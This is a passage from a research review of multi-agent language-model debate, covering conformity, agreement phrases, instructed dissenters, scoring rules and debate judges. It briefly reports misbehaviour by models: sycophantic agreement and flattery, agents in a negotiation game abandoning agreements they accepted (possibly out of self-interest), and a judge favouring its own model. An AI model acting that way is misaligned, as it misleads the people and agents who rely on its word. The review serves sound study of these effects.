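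The letters are also an imperfect record of when the copies agreed. In a printed conversation about world hunger, one copy of Ministral argued for the $200 rate but ended its first turn with the letter for working free. In the next turn, that copy chose the paid option, while the other wrote that its partner's argument strengthened the case for being paid and then chose the free one. The software counted two turns of disagreement, though both copies had argued for the $200 rate from the start.

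### Debates that settle quickly and debates that don't

In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) had pairs of models use a photograph and a title to work out product details that a shop listing doesn't state, such as the shape of a pendant. The pairs often reached consensus within one or two rounds. When GPT-4o debated a copy of itself about 1,610 products, the number of changed answers fell from 70 in the first exchange to 20 later on. Models that changed disputed answers at a constant rate would also produce a fall like this, because fewer products would remain in dispute. From the second exchange on, more changes made answers worse than better.

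Other pairs in the same study never settled. Copies of Phi-3.5, a much weaker model, changed their answers on about 600 products in the first exchange and were still changing answers on about 300 after four exchanges. In one debate between different models, Llama 3.2 correctly classified a shoe as an ankle boot and Phi-3.5 called it knee-high. After reading each other's reasons, they swapped answers. Each wrote that it had looked again, and neither used an agreement token.

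Most of the eventual unanimity appears to come from agents reading one another's answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* compares debate with a version in which agents only reflect on their own answers. By the twelfth round, roughly 94–99% of initially divided groups were unanimous under debate, compared with about 36% under reflection. Few debating agents were still revising their answers by then.

The first exchange can also scatter answers. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), independent first answers left 0.4% of 500 questions without a majority, but one round of standard debate raised that to 15.2%. On a second, harder set of questions, the share rose from 5.6% to 14.2%. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that all three agents agreed in 13.4% of final rounds before training that rewarded consensus, and in 43.4% afterwards. Formatting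 probably explains some of the low initial figure, since the software could not read 11% of the responses before that training and 0.6% after it. Still, not every group of models reaches consensus quickly by default.

### Shared wording and shared positions

Agents' wording and positions can converge at different speeds. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) had groups of two, three or five different models write short thematic labels for online comments. The models took turns revising their labels for one to five rounds, then each wrote a final label from a summary of the whole discussion. The overlap in wording increased throughout, with the largest gains at the end, which the use of a summary in the last step may explain.

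The researchers also estimated the labels' "intrinsic dimension", roughly the number of independent ways in which their meanings vary. It fell from 7.94 to 0.64 in groups of three and from 7.66 to 0.42 in groups of five, with the steepest drop at the first exchange in both. It barely changed in pairs, going from 13.55 to 13.11. The final values for the larger groups are hard to take literally, because even points along a line have a dimension of one. Near-identical labels can distort this kind of estimate, so the timing of the drop is more believable than its size.

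In one discussion, five models started with labels that included "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Misguided Compassion" and "Compassion Fatigue & Blaming Policy". All five ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". Parfenova and colleagues treat this as a loss of nuance. The final label combines parts of several proposals but omits the charge that compassion enables bad behaviour.

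In longer conversations, style and position can separate completely. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. An attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that conversations settle into from different starting points. When a model debated its own copy, the conversation tended to settle into a style and content specific to that model, even when the researchers removed the opposing roles.

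When two different models debated, their final turns were on average 23.6% closer in meaning than the final turns each produced when debating a copy of itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68.0% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than in their debates against copies. Each model filled in a questionnaire about its stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral from both sides, but Grok held its assigned stance even where its writing grew more like its partner's.

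Another model scored how much each turn agreed with the partner, from 0 to 1. When models debated their own copies with instructions to take opposite sides, Nemotron averaged 0.837 and Grok 0.123. Agreeable language is evidently a stable habit of some models and can continue even when the task calls for opposition. It also spreads between models, which praised their partner or the conversation more when they debated Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they debated themselves.

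An extreme case comes from free conversation with no task. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes versions of the open model Olmo that talked to themselves and fell into two-turn loops of polite phrases such as "Thank you for", some as early as the second turn. These loops contained no position for either side to agree with.

### What happens inside a model that changes its stance

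If a model's words of agreement came before any internal change, that would support the idea that the words lead. Simhi and colleagues looked for such a delay. They recorded the activity inside the network at the moment a copy chose A or B, and used it to train a probe, a simple classifier, to separate turns that agreed with the partner's last choice from turns that didn't. The probe gives higher scores to turns whose activity is more typical of agreement.

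In single conversations, the scores changed direction in more than half of the turns, so the researchers pooled scores from the turns in which one copy switched to its partner's choice. They made a separate pool for each of the next three turns, and compared each pool with scores from conversations in which the two copies had agreed from the start. Let *q* be the probability that a random score from a pool is higher than a random score from those conversations. The distance between the two sets of scores is $2|q-0.5|$, so it is 0 if they are alike and 0.4 if *q* is 0.3.

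Just after a switch, the scores still differed from those of settled agreement. The distance shrank over the following turns but stayed above the 0.04–0.09 expected by chance. Simhi and colleagues conclude that models express agreement before their internal state fully reflects it.

The remaining difference may instead reflect the persona. A copy that has switched still has a system prompt telling it to favour the other option, and the probe may pick up that conflict. The comparison conversations also probably involved easier choices, since the two copies agreed immediately despite opposite instructions. In each of those conversations, one copy was already going against its persona. A fairer test would use the same data to compare only these copies with the ones that switched later, on similar choices. If a difference remained, the case for a delay would be much stronger.

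The researchers also found more hedging from Qwen and Gemma in the three turns after a change. This increase would be expected even without lingering doubt, because the prompt had told the copies to announce a change, and the list of hedging phrases includes ways of doing so, such as "I was wrong", "convinced me" and "change my position".

One of their checks supports the opposite view. The pooled scores followed the pooled rate of agreement at least as well at the first token of a turn (a fit of 0.67) as at the final choice (0.59), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a flat line. Whatever the probe detects is already there when the turn begins. However, the pooled scores and the agreement rate both mostly rise as conversations go on, so a match between them is weak evidence about what happens in any one turn.

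### Whether an opening commits the rest of the turn

According to the commitment hypothesis, an agreeing opening makes an agreeing conclusion more likely than a different opening would, because the model continues from its own words. The rival view is that the model was already likely to give its peer's answer, and "I agree" only reflects this. Both views predict that turns which open with "I agree" will usually end with the peer's answer, so counting such turns can't show which view is right.

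*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) makes the commitment argument for yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 began 95.67% of its replies with "yes" or "no", and ChatGPT began 98.40% that way. If a question takes several steps to work out, a model that starts this way answers before it has done them, and its explanation then has to fit the answer. Many later models reason at length before the visible reply, so a "good point" in that reply comes too late to influence the reasoning, although it could still affect how the model presents the result.

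The closest direct test is *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), which used 22 open models. Each model received a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then a second question about the same thing, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote the first answer on the model's behalf, as "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The two versions were otherwise identical, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that one word.

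Armstrong measured the effect as the difference between the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of answering "yes" to the second question after a forced "yes" and after a forced "no". If a model answers "yes" 73% of the time after a "yes" and 50% of the time after a "no", the log-odds are 1 and 0, and the effect is 1. Each forced answer shifted the network's activity along much the same direction, whatever the topic. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models.

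So a word that a model did not choose can change what it answers next, though not always toward repeating "yes". In three instruction-tuned models, pushing along the "yes" direction made "yes" less likely for between 14% and 49% of the second questions, and in another for 96%. Armstrong's models also answered in single words across separate turns. A polite opening such as "good point" could have a much smaller effect, because it leaves the answer open, while "yes" is itself an answer.

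There is good evidence that some of the pull toward agreement exists before the model writes its first word. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a user's stated opinion affects the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, where it biases which answer the model retrieves. Disabling a small set of components that carry the opinion substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. A peer's answer may have the same effect, although this experiment tested users' opinions.

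A model can, however, lean toward agreement before it has decided to agree. As in the game of twenty questions, it may not settle on anything until the software draws a token. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same point about models asked to choose a secret number.

The same applies to a turn's opening. Suppose a model gives agreeing openings a total probability of 60% and other openings 40%. The model leans toward agreement, but random sampling decides which opening it writes, and the rest of the turn continues from there. The commitment hypothesis and its rival could each be right about different turns. If one kind of opening is nearly certain, the first words mostly reflect a lean that was already strong, but if the probabilities are close, a few words could change whether the model ends up agreeing.

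Praise and agreement may also behave differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines echoing a user's false claim and flattering the user as separate behaviours, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites evidence that the two are separable inside models. A model can call an argument excellent and still reject it. The coders in Kim and Mitchell's discussions did a milder version of this when they expressed appreciation for a view before opposing it. So any commitment effect should be stronger for "I agree" than for "excellent point".

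### Agreements that agents did not keep

If expressing agreement firmly committed an agent, it should also constrain what the agent does next. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested pairs of agents in a negotiation game. The agents had private projects that needed different mixtures of shared resources, such as wood and stone. They exchanged up to five messages each, then placed their orders at the same time. If the combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing. The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and played 720 games of four rounds.

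Agents abandoned an agreement in 492 of the 2,880 rounds (17.1%), and in 41.7% of the rounds where orders exceeded supply. The share of agreements that failed may be higher than 17.1%, because that figure also counts any rounds without an agreement to break. By subtraction, about 300 of the 492 broken agreements did not lead to excessive orders, so the pair's result alone would not have revealed them.

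In some cases, the agent that had proposed a division ignored it, working out a new order from scratch in its private notes without mentioning the proposal. In others, an agent proposed a plan, its partner accepted, and the proposer then ordered whatever gave it the higher reward. This may be forgetting or self-interest, and the researchers don't claim to separate the two. Giving one pair of models full information about each other's projects hardly changed the rate of broken agreements, from 14.8% to 13.8%.

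A language model identified the broken agreements, and its labels matched human judgments only moderately well on a sample of 40 rounds. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the game shows that agreement in one message can have little effect on a later action, particularly when the agent recalculates before acting. This is consistent with Armstrong's results, because a word can shift the probability of the next answer without determining it.

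Early proposals had some influence. In 12.9% of rounds, an agent told its partner explicitly how much to take, usually in the very first message. In the first round of games with unchanging projects, before the pair had exchanged much information, agents followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly, with 12.2% leading to the best available result and 8.2% to a worse one. These agents deferred to a proposed number, which they could have done with or without words of agreement.

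### An experiment that would decide

No published experiment appears to have inserted, banned or reworded agreeing openings in a debate between models and then measured their answers. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) comes close, but it changes the wording of the message a model receives, not the model's own opening. It found that small changes in phrasing can have large effects. Across 106 models, adding "I've settled on Luna" to a question about whether Luna was the better choice raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average. Ending a statement with "right?" lowered agreement in some models, including by 32 points in Claude Fable 5.

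*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) had a different purpose, but its technique could test whether words of agreement lead or follow the agreement itself. The researchers inserted text at the start of a model's reasoning or reply, for choices as minor as a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler, and recorded whether the model went along with the text, resisted it or noticed that it had been inserted. The insertions printed in the paper run to hundreds of characters, but in a debate it would be enough to insert two or three words.

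An experiment to decide between the two views could start from saved debates, stopped just before an agent writes its second answer. The software would write the opening words of the turn, and the model would complete it. Suppose that when the model writes the whole turn itself, 40 of 100 turns open with "I agree", and the agent adopts the peer's answer in 36 of those 40 and in 6 of the other 60. The table gives the number of adoptions each view predicts in another 100 turns from the same starting points.

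| Opening | If openings only report | If openings fully commit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 42 | 42 |
| "I agree", in every turn | 42 | 90 |
| Any other opening, in every turn | 42 | 10 |

If 60 adoptions followed a forced "I agree", the words would have some effect but explain less than half of the difference between agreeing and other turns. The test should also include "good point", which, unlike "I agree", a model can write before rejecting the peer's answer without contradicting itself. A neutral opening of the same length would show whether any interruption changes the answer. The researchers would need to report results for right and wrong peer answers separately and check whether models detect the inserted words.

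If the question has no answer key, someone has to judge whether the completed turn expresses real agreement. The rubric in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) would work for this, because under it a judge rates support for the peer's central position and ignores politeness.

All this concerns the agent that writes the agreeing words. To test whether the words also influence the other agents, the software could delete phrases such as "I agree" or "good point" from the copy of the turn that those agents read, but keep the reasons and the answer. The writer's own copy would stay unchanged. If the other agents still changed their answers just as often, the deleted phrases had not been influencing them.

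## Whether keeping disagreement alive improves the result

An agent that disagrees can correct a group's wrong answer, but it can also talk the group out of a right one. Suppose a dissenter gets a group to replace a wrong answer with the right one 30% of the time, and a right answer with a wrong one 15% of the time. If the group starts out right on 30% of questions, the dissenter raises its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points. If it starts out right on 80%, the dissenter lowers its accuracy by 6 points. At these rates, dissent improves accuracy only when the group's first answers are right less than two-thirds of the time.

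More disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, and a dissenting agent tends to look good on questions that models usually get wrong. A debate also uses several times as many tokens as a single answer, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote among independent answers that uses as many tokens in total, but few studies make that comparison. Motger and colleagues concluded that designers had settled on the usual features of debate by convention rather than systematic comparison, and they left benchmarks that account for cost to future work.

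### Telling an agent to disagree

The idea of instructed dissent goes back to Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They found that a model asked to reflect on its own answer seldom changes it, even when the answer is wrong. Their remedy uses two debaters and a judge. The first debater answers the question. The second is told that it disagrees with the first debater's points and must give its reasons and its own answer. The debate lasts at most three rounds, and the judge can end it after any round by declaring that one side has the solution.

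They tested this on 200 arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and back down at 3 m/s, and the debaters have to find her average speed. The first answer was 2 m/s, the average of the two speeds. The first turn to reach the right answer, 1.5 m/s, began with "That's a good point. But", so an agreeing phrase can open a correction even in a debate set up for disagreement.

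With this method, GPT-3.5 solved 37.0% of the puzzles, compared with 26.0% alone, 27.5% after reflecting on its answer and 29.5% with a vote among several of its answers. That is 15 more puzzles than with the vote. The debate generated 2.46 times as many tokens as a single step-by-step answer, but Liang and colleagues don't state how many answers went into the vote, so the two methods may have generated different numbers of tokens. They also set the sampling temperature to 0 in their experiments. If they did so for the vote too, its answers would have been nearly identical, and voting would have made little difference.

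Their translation experiments are more informative about the amount of disagreement. On a scale where 0 means identical wording, the difference between the first translation and the current one was 49.7 in debates and 19.3 when a model reflected alone. Human raters also scored the debated translations higher for sentences with ambiguous words (3.78 out of 5, against 3.43). When the prompt required the debaters to disagree on every point, they did so 98.8% of the time, but the translations were worse than under a milder prompt that did not require full agreement. Forcing debates to continue after the judge would have stopped them also made the translations worse.

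In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) retested the design with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. On medical exam questions, it was the weakest of seven systems. Its best score was 58%, while a single agent and a vote among one model's answers each reached 60%. Averaged over all the tests, the debate's final answers were less accurate than the first debater's opening answers. The researchers attribute this to the second debater contradicting right answers as well as wrong ones.

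They then added a line to the prompt telling the agent to agree with the others a given percentage of the time. On 376 medical licensing questions, raising that percentage improved the system's accuracy by about 15%. At 90%, the system went from worst to best on the full set of medical exam questions, ahead of the vote. This is direct evidence that a debate can have too much disagreement. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose the setting on a subset of the same questions. The setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for another model, Mixtral 8x7B, and the agreement prompt had little effect on one of the other debate systems.

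On puzzles of the kind that Liang and colleagues used, the pattern reversed, and more disagreement gave better answers. This would be expected if the first answer is usually the tempting wrong one. The evidence is thin because there were only 50 puzzles, each with two options, and the best scores of the seven systems ranged from 48% to 56%, close to guessing. The debate with an instructed dissenter reached 52% and the vote 56%, so the debate's earlier lead over voting did not reappear. The debate cost less, however, at about $0.50 for the whole set compared with $0.75.

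Other prompts with a similar purpose have had little effect. Yao and colleagues' "troublemaker" personas raised CommonsenseQA scores by about one point at most. Wynn and colleagues promised a payoff for right answers, but this did not reduce harmful flips.

### A dissenter on a medical team

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, added a dissenter to teams of agents that answer medical questions. They call it a catfish agent, after the practice of putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving. A moderator agent first rates the question's difficulty. On basic questions, the catfish agent only comments on the moderator's answer. On intermediate questions, it joins a group of specialists and objects if they agree without discussing the case. The more readily they agreed, the more forcefully it objects. On advanced questions, it moves between several teams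 and chooses its own specialty.

The researchers tested versions of the system on difficult questions from a medical exam, using GPT-4o. "Silent agreement" is the share of intermediate questions on which no agent responded when invited to discuss the answer.

| Catfish agent | Accuracy, all questions | Silent agreement | Accuracy when agents did discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 61.8% | 38.5% |
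| Advises the moderator only | 39% | 51.5% | 37.5% |
| Joins the team only | 44% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 23.3% | 45.5% |
| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 17.1% | 55.2% |

Silence became less common and accuracy rose, but getting agents to talk can't fully explain the improvement. If the catfish helped only in that way, accuracy in the cases the agents discussed should have stayed about the same. It rose from 5 of 13 correct to 16 of 29, although numbers this small leave room for chance. The catfish also proposes answers, so it acts as an extra specialist as well as a dissenter. To separate the effects of these roles, the researchers would need to test an additional agent that isn't instructed to object.

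In one of the older systems examined, errors were also no more common after silence than after discussion. Its agents were silent on 64.0% of all the exam questions and on 61.9% of those they got wrong. In a second system, errors were more common after silence, as its agents were silent on 61.0% of all questions and on 68.1% of those they got wrong.

The questions favour a dissenter, since they came from subsets selected partly because models did badly on them. On one test, PubMedQA, GPT-4o alone got 9% right, while guessing among the three possible answers (yes, no and maybe) would get about a third. The team with the catfish got 37%. When first answers are wrong that often, almost any pressure to change them will help.

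The full catfish system beat a vote among GPT-4o's step-by-step answers on seven of nine tests, scoring 50% against 37% on the exam questions. But Wang and colleagues don't match the amount of computation the two methods use, and a team that talks for several rounds probably uses far more tokens than the vote did. They name reducing this overhead as future work.

### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

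The catfish agent draws on research about devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against a group whatever their own views. One study that Wang and colleagues cite gives a reason to doubt the approach. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, published in 2001 by the psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared groups in which one member really held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue for that view. The assigned role had three versions, in which the other members knew that the advocate believed the argument, knew that the advocate did not, or had no information either way.

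The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates. Even when people knew that the advocate believed the argument, the advocate was less effective than the sincere dissenter, so being assigned to disagree seems to weaken dissent, as do doubts about sincerity. Perhaps people engage less with an objection that someone was required to make. The study measured the ideas people produced after hearing the dissent, which is closer to measuring the diversity of research proposals than accuracy on an exam.

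A prompted dissenter resembles the devil's advocate in that its objection comes from an instruction. An agent that must always disagree will object to a right answer as readily as to a wrong one, so the fact that it objects is no evidence that anything is wrong. Only the content of the objection can help. In the jacket example, agent A was closer to the sincere dissenter. It reached £48 by working on the question before it had read the other answers, and its disagreement was therefore some evidence of a mistake. (Calling this sincere implies nothing about whether a model has beliefs.)

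The catfish agent falls between the two, since it can decide not to object. In one printed case, a woman had diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure. The first team leaned toward replacing one of her drugs with one of two similar kidney-protecting drugs. The catfish argued for adding a different drug, amlodipine, to control her blood pressure first, and the team agreed. In the final review the catfish chose not to intervene, and the moderator correctly settled on one of the two drugs the team had originally favoured. The catfish had argued for a wrong answer and the group ended up roughly where it began, though Wang and colleagues present the case as a success for the catfish. In another case, the catfish pointed out that a scan would expose a pregnant patient's fetus to radiation, and the moderator changed a wrong answer to the right one.

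The human result may not apply to the agents that receive an objection. People may discount a devil's advocate because they know the role was assigned. A model has only the text, so an objection should have the same effect whether it is sincere or assigned, unless the prompt reveals that the dissenter was told to disagree. Researchers could test this by showing agents identical objections and varying only whether the prompt reveals that instruction.

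### Changing the prompts or the scoring

Pitre and colleagues propose ConsensAgent, a system that rewrites the agents' prompts during a debate based on how the agents interact. It aims to make them engage with each other's arguments while still reaching consensus efficiently, not to prolong disagreement. Pitre and colleagues report that it was more accurate than single agents and other multi-agent systems on six reasoning tests with three models.

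*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) changes both the prompt and how the final answer is chosen. The prompt warns that some agents may be spreading wrong answers on purpose. Each agent must identify specific errors in the others' reasoning, must not adopt an answer just because most agents hold it, and must keep its own answer if it can't tell whether the others are right. The final answer depends on a score that covers every round, while a standard debate counts only the last.

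Each agent's first answer gets 20 points. In the first exchange, an agent that keeps its answer adds another 10 points to it. If the agent switches, the old answer loses 12.5 points and the new one gains 15. These amounts shrink in later rounds, when conformity is more likely to have influenced the agents.

The researchers tested the two changes separately. The figures are average percentage accuracy. The two columns may not cover the same tests, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

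| Prompt and decision | After one exchange | After two exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, final vote | 54.06 | 62.71 |
| Critical prompt, final vote | 55.73 | 62.50 |
| Standard prompt, score | 61.41 | 69.17 |
| Critical prompt, score | 64.43 | 70.42 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the scoring. With a final vote, the critical prompt added 1.7 points after one exchange and nothing after two. An instruction to resist the majority was similarly weak in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, where it prevented more beneficial adoptions than harmful ones.

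Some of the printed replies suggest why the prompt did so little. One question asked agents to decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG" by moving each letter back three places, which gives "ENCRYPTED WORD". An agent with the critical prompt, which required it to find errors, wrongly faulted a peer's correct answer and insisted that the second word should also be "ENCRYPTED", but it still chose the right option.

Cui and colleagues justify the score by arguing that a switch suggests the agent has found a better answer. But the score favours agents that keep their answers. After one exchange, an agent that kept its answer has given it 30 points, while an agent that switched has given only 15 to its new answer and left 7.5 with the old one. This doesn't help in the jacket example, where £50 beats £48 by 75 points to 7.5.

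The score matters most when the last round ends in a tie, which can easily happen in the groups of four that the researchers used for most tests. Suppose three agents start with one answer and the fourth with another, and then one of the three switches to the fourth agent's answer. A final vote is tied at two each, but the original majority's answer scores 67.5 points and the other scores 45. Much of the gain may therefore come from including the agents' first, independent answers in the count.

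A plain vote on those first answers would test this and take less computation than any of the four versions. The comparison doesn't include one, even though Cui and colleagues point out that first answers can be better than a debate's final answers. It also doesn't include a result for a single agent. Most of the groups combined a 7-billion-parameter model with one about ten times its size, and the larger model might have done better alone.

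### Choosing whose answers an agent reads

A designer can also leave the agents' instructions alone and restrict what they read. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, do this with a system called DEAR. After each round, software measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, and averages the two into a number $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. For a group of *V* agents, it then calculates

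$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V+\sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V+\sum_k e_{ik}},$$

where $b_{ij}$ stands for agent *i*'s tendency to consult agent *j*, and $u_i$ for its uncertainty about its peers. If there are three agents, and A's similarity is 0.9 to B and 0.6 to C, the tendencies are 0.20 and 0.13 and the uncertainty is 0.67.

These numbers measure resemblance, which is only indirect evidence of who is right, so the system has to learn how to use them. One small network selects which peers' answers each agent reads in the next round, and another sets how random each agent's sampling is. The researchers trained both networks on questions with known answers, rewarding them when the debate ended in the correct answer, and left the language models unchanged.

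The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B on four maths tests and four tests of knowledge and general reasoning, with tokens per question in thousands.

| Method | Maths, accuracy | Maths, tokens | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 4.5 | 68.2% | 3.0 |
| Vote among 16 answers | 66.6% | 23.7 | 66.9% | 11.9 |
| Standard debate | 65.3% | 33.5 | 65.5% | 24.3 |
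| DEAR | 72.3% | 10.9 | 73.7% | 7.6 |

DEAR beat a vote that used more tokens, the best result for any of these methods once token use is taken into account. Having agents read selected peers also worked better than having them read everyone or no one. On maths, the gain came from two of the four tests. DEAR scored 94.0% on one of the others, against 93.0% for the ordinary vote, and 36.7% on the last, the same as the 16-answer vote.

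The vote had no training, however. A fairer comparison would be with a method that uses the same labelled questions, for instance to train a network that picks the best of several independent answers. Wu, Song and colleagues also tested newer models. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DEAR averaged 62.6% on maths and standard debate averaged 49.3%, but they didn't compare DEAR with voting on the newer models. None of the accuracy figures show whether disagreement lasted longer under DEAR.

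The method in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* makes disagreement rarer. A leader agent answers first and consults peers, one at a time, only if its answer's token probabilities indicate uncertainty. The first peer challenges the answer, and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, another peer offers support, and an expert agent may follow. The leader always makes the final decision.

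This directs objections to the questions where they are most likely to help. In a sample of 2,000 answers to maths problems, the leader was right 85.5% of the time when every token in its answer had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when at least one token had a probability below 0.5. At the rates in the earlier invented example, objections would do harm in the first group and help in the second.

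With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 maths problems, the method scored 87.2% and used about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens. Standard debate scored 74.8% with 11,800 tokens, which was worse than the 80.0% of a single answer. When the researchers ran their method five times and took a vote among the results, it scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens. That was 1.6 points, or eight problems, better than the ordinary vote with almost the same number of tokens. The accuracy gain is small, and the main benefit is reaching the accuracy of a vote with about a fifth of the tokens.

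The results for GPT-4.1-mini need more caution. As a single agent, it scored 73.0% on these problems but 79.8% on a set of only the hardest ones. A higher score on harder problems is odd, and it may mean that the software misread some of the answers. If so, part of any improvement could come from clearer formatting.

### Opposite sides before a judge

Assigning each debater a side to defend keeps them disagreeing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports the best-known success with this format. Two models argued for different answers to questions about a text that they could read but the judge could not. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

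Here the debate gave the judge information from the text, which a vote among equally uninformed judges could not have supplied. Later in 2024, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues tested how much the benefit depends on the judge lacking information. Debate helped model judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information, its results were mixed compared with having the judge answer directly. The type of judge also matters. In the 2026 comparison of people and weaker models as judges, debate corrected the people's judgments but not the models'.

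None of this carries over easily to a group of equals answering the same question. Chen, Niu and colleagues argue that the format rewards a persuasive falsehood as much as a persuasive truth, and in their tests it did worse than a single agent.

A model judge may also be biased. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 200 translation debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The judge preferred GPT-4's side by 136 to 52 when GPT-4 spoke second, and by 120 to 77 when GPT-4 spoke first. They interpret this as bias toward the judge's own model. But human raters also preferred GPT-4's translations when each model worked alone, so a fair judge might have favoured GPT-4 too.

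### Mixing different models

Groups that combine different models need no instruction to disagree, because the models tend to make different mistakes. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. The debates often did no better than a single step-by-step answer or a vote among several answers from one model, even when they used much more computation. Combining different models consistently improved the debate methods.

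That finding compares mixed debates with debates between copies of one model. But a vote is also more accurate when the models make different mistakes, because their wrong answers are less likely to coincide. The test should therefore be whether a mixed debate beats a vote among the same models.

In Wynn and colleagues' study, debate improved the scores of a group made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral on two of three tests. But even after debating, the group scored lower on all three tests than three copies of GPT-4o-mini that voted without discussion. Adding weaker models to create disagreement lowered the group's scores far more than debate raised them.
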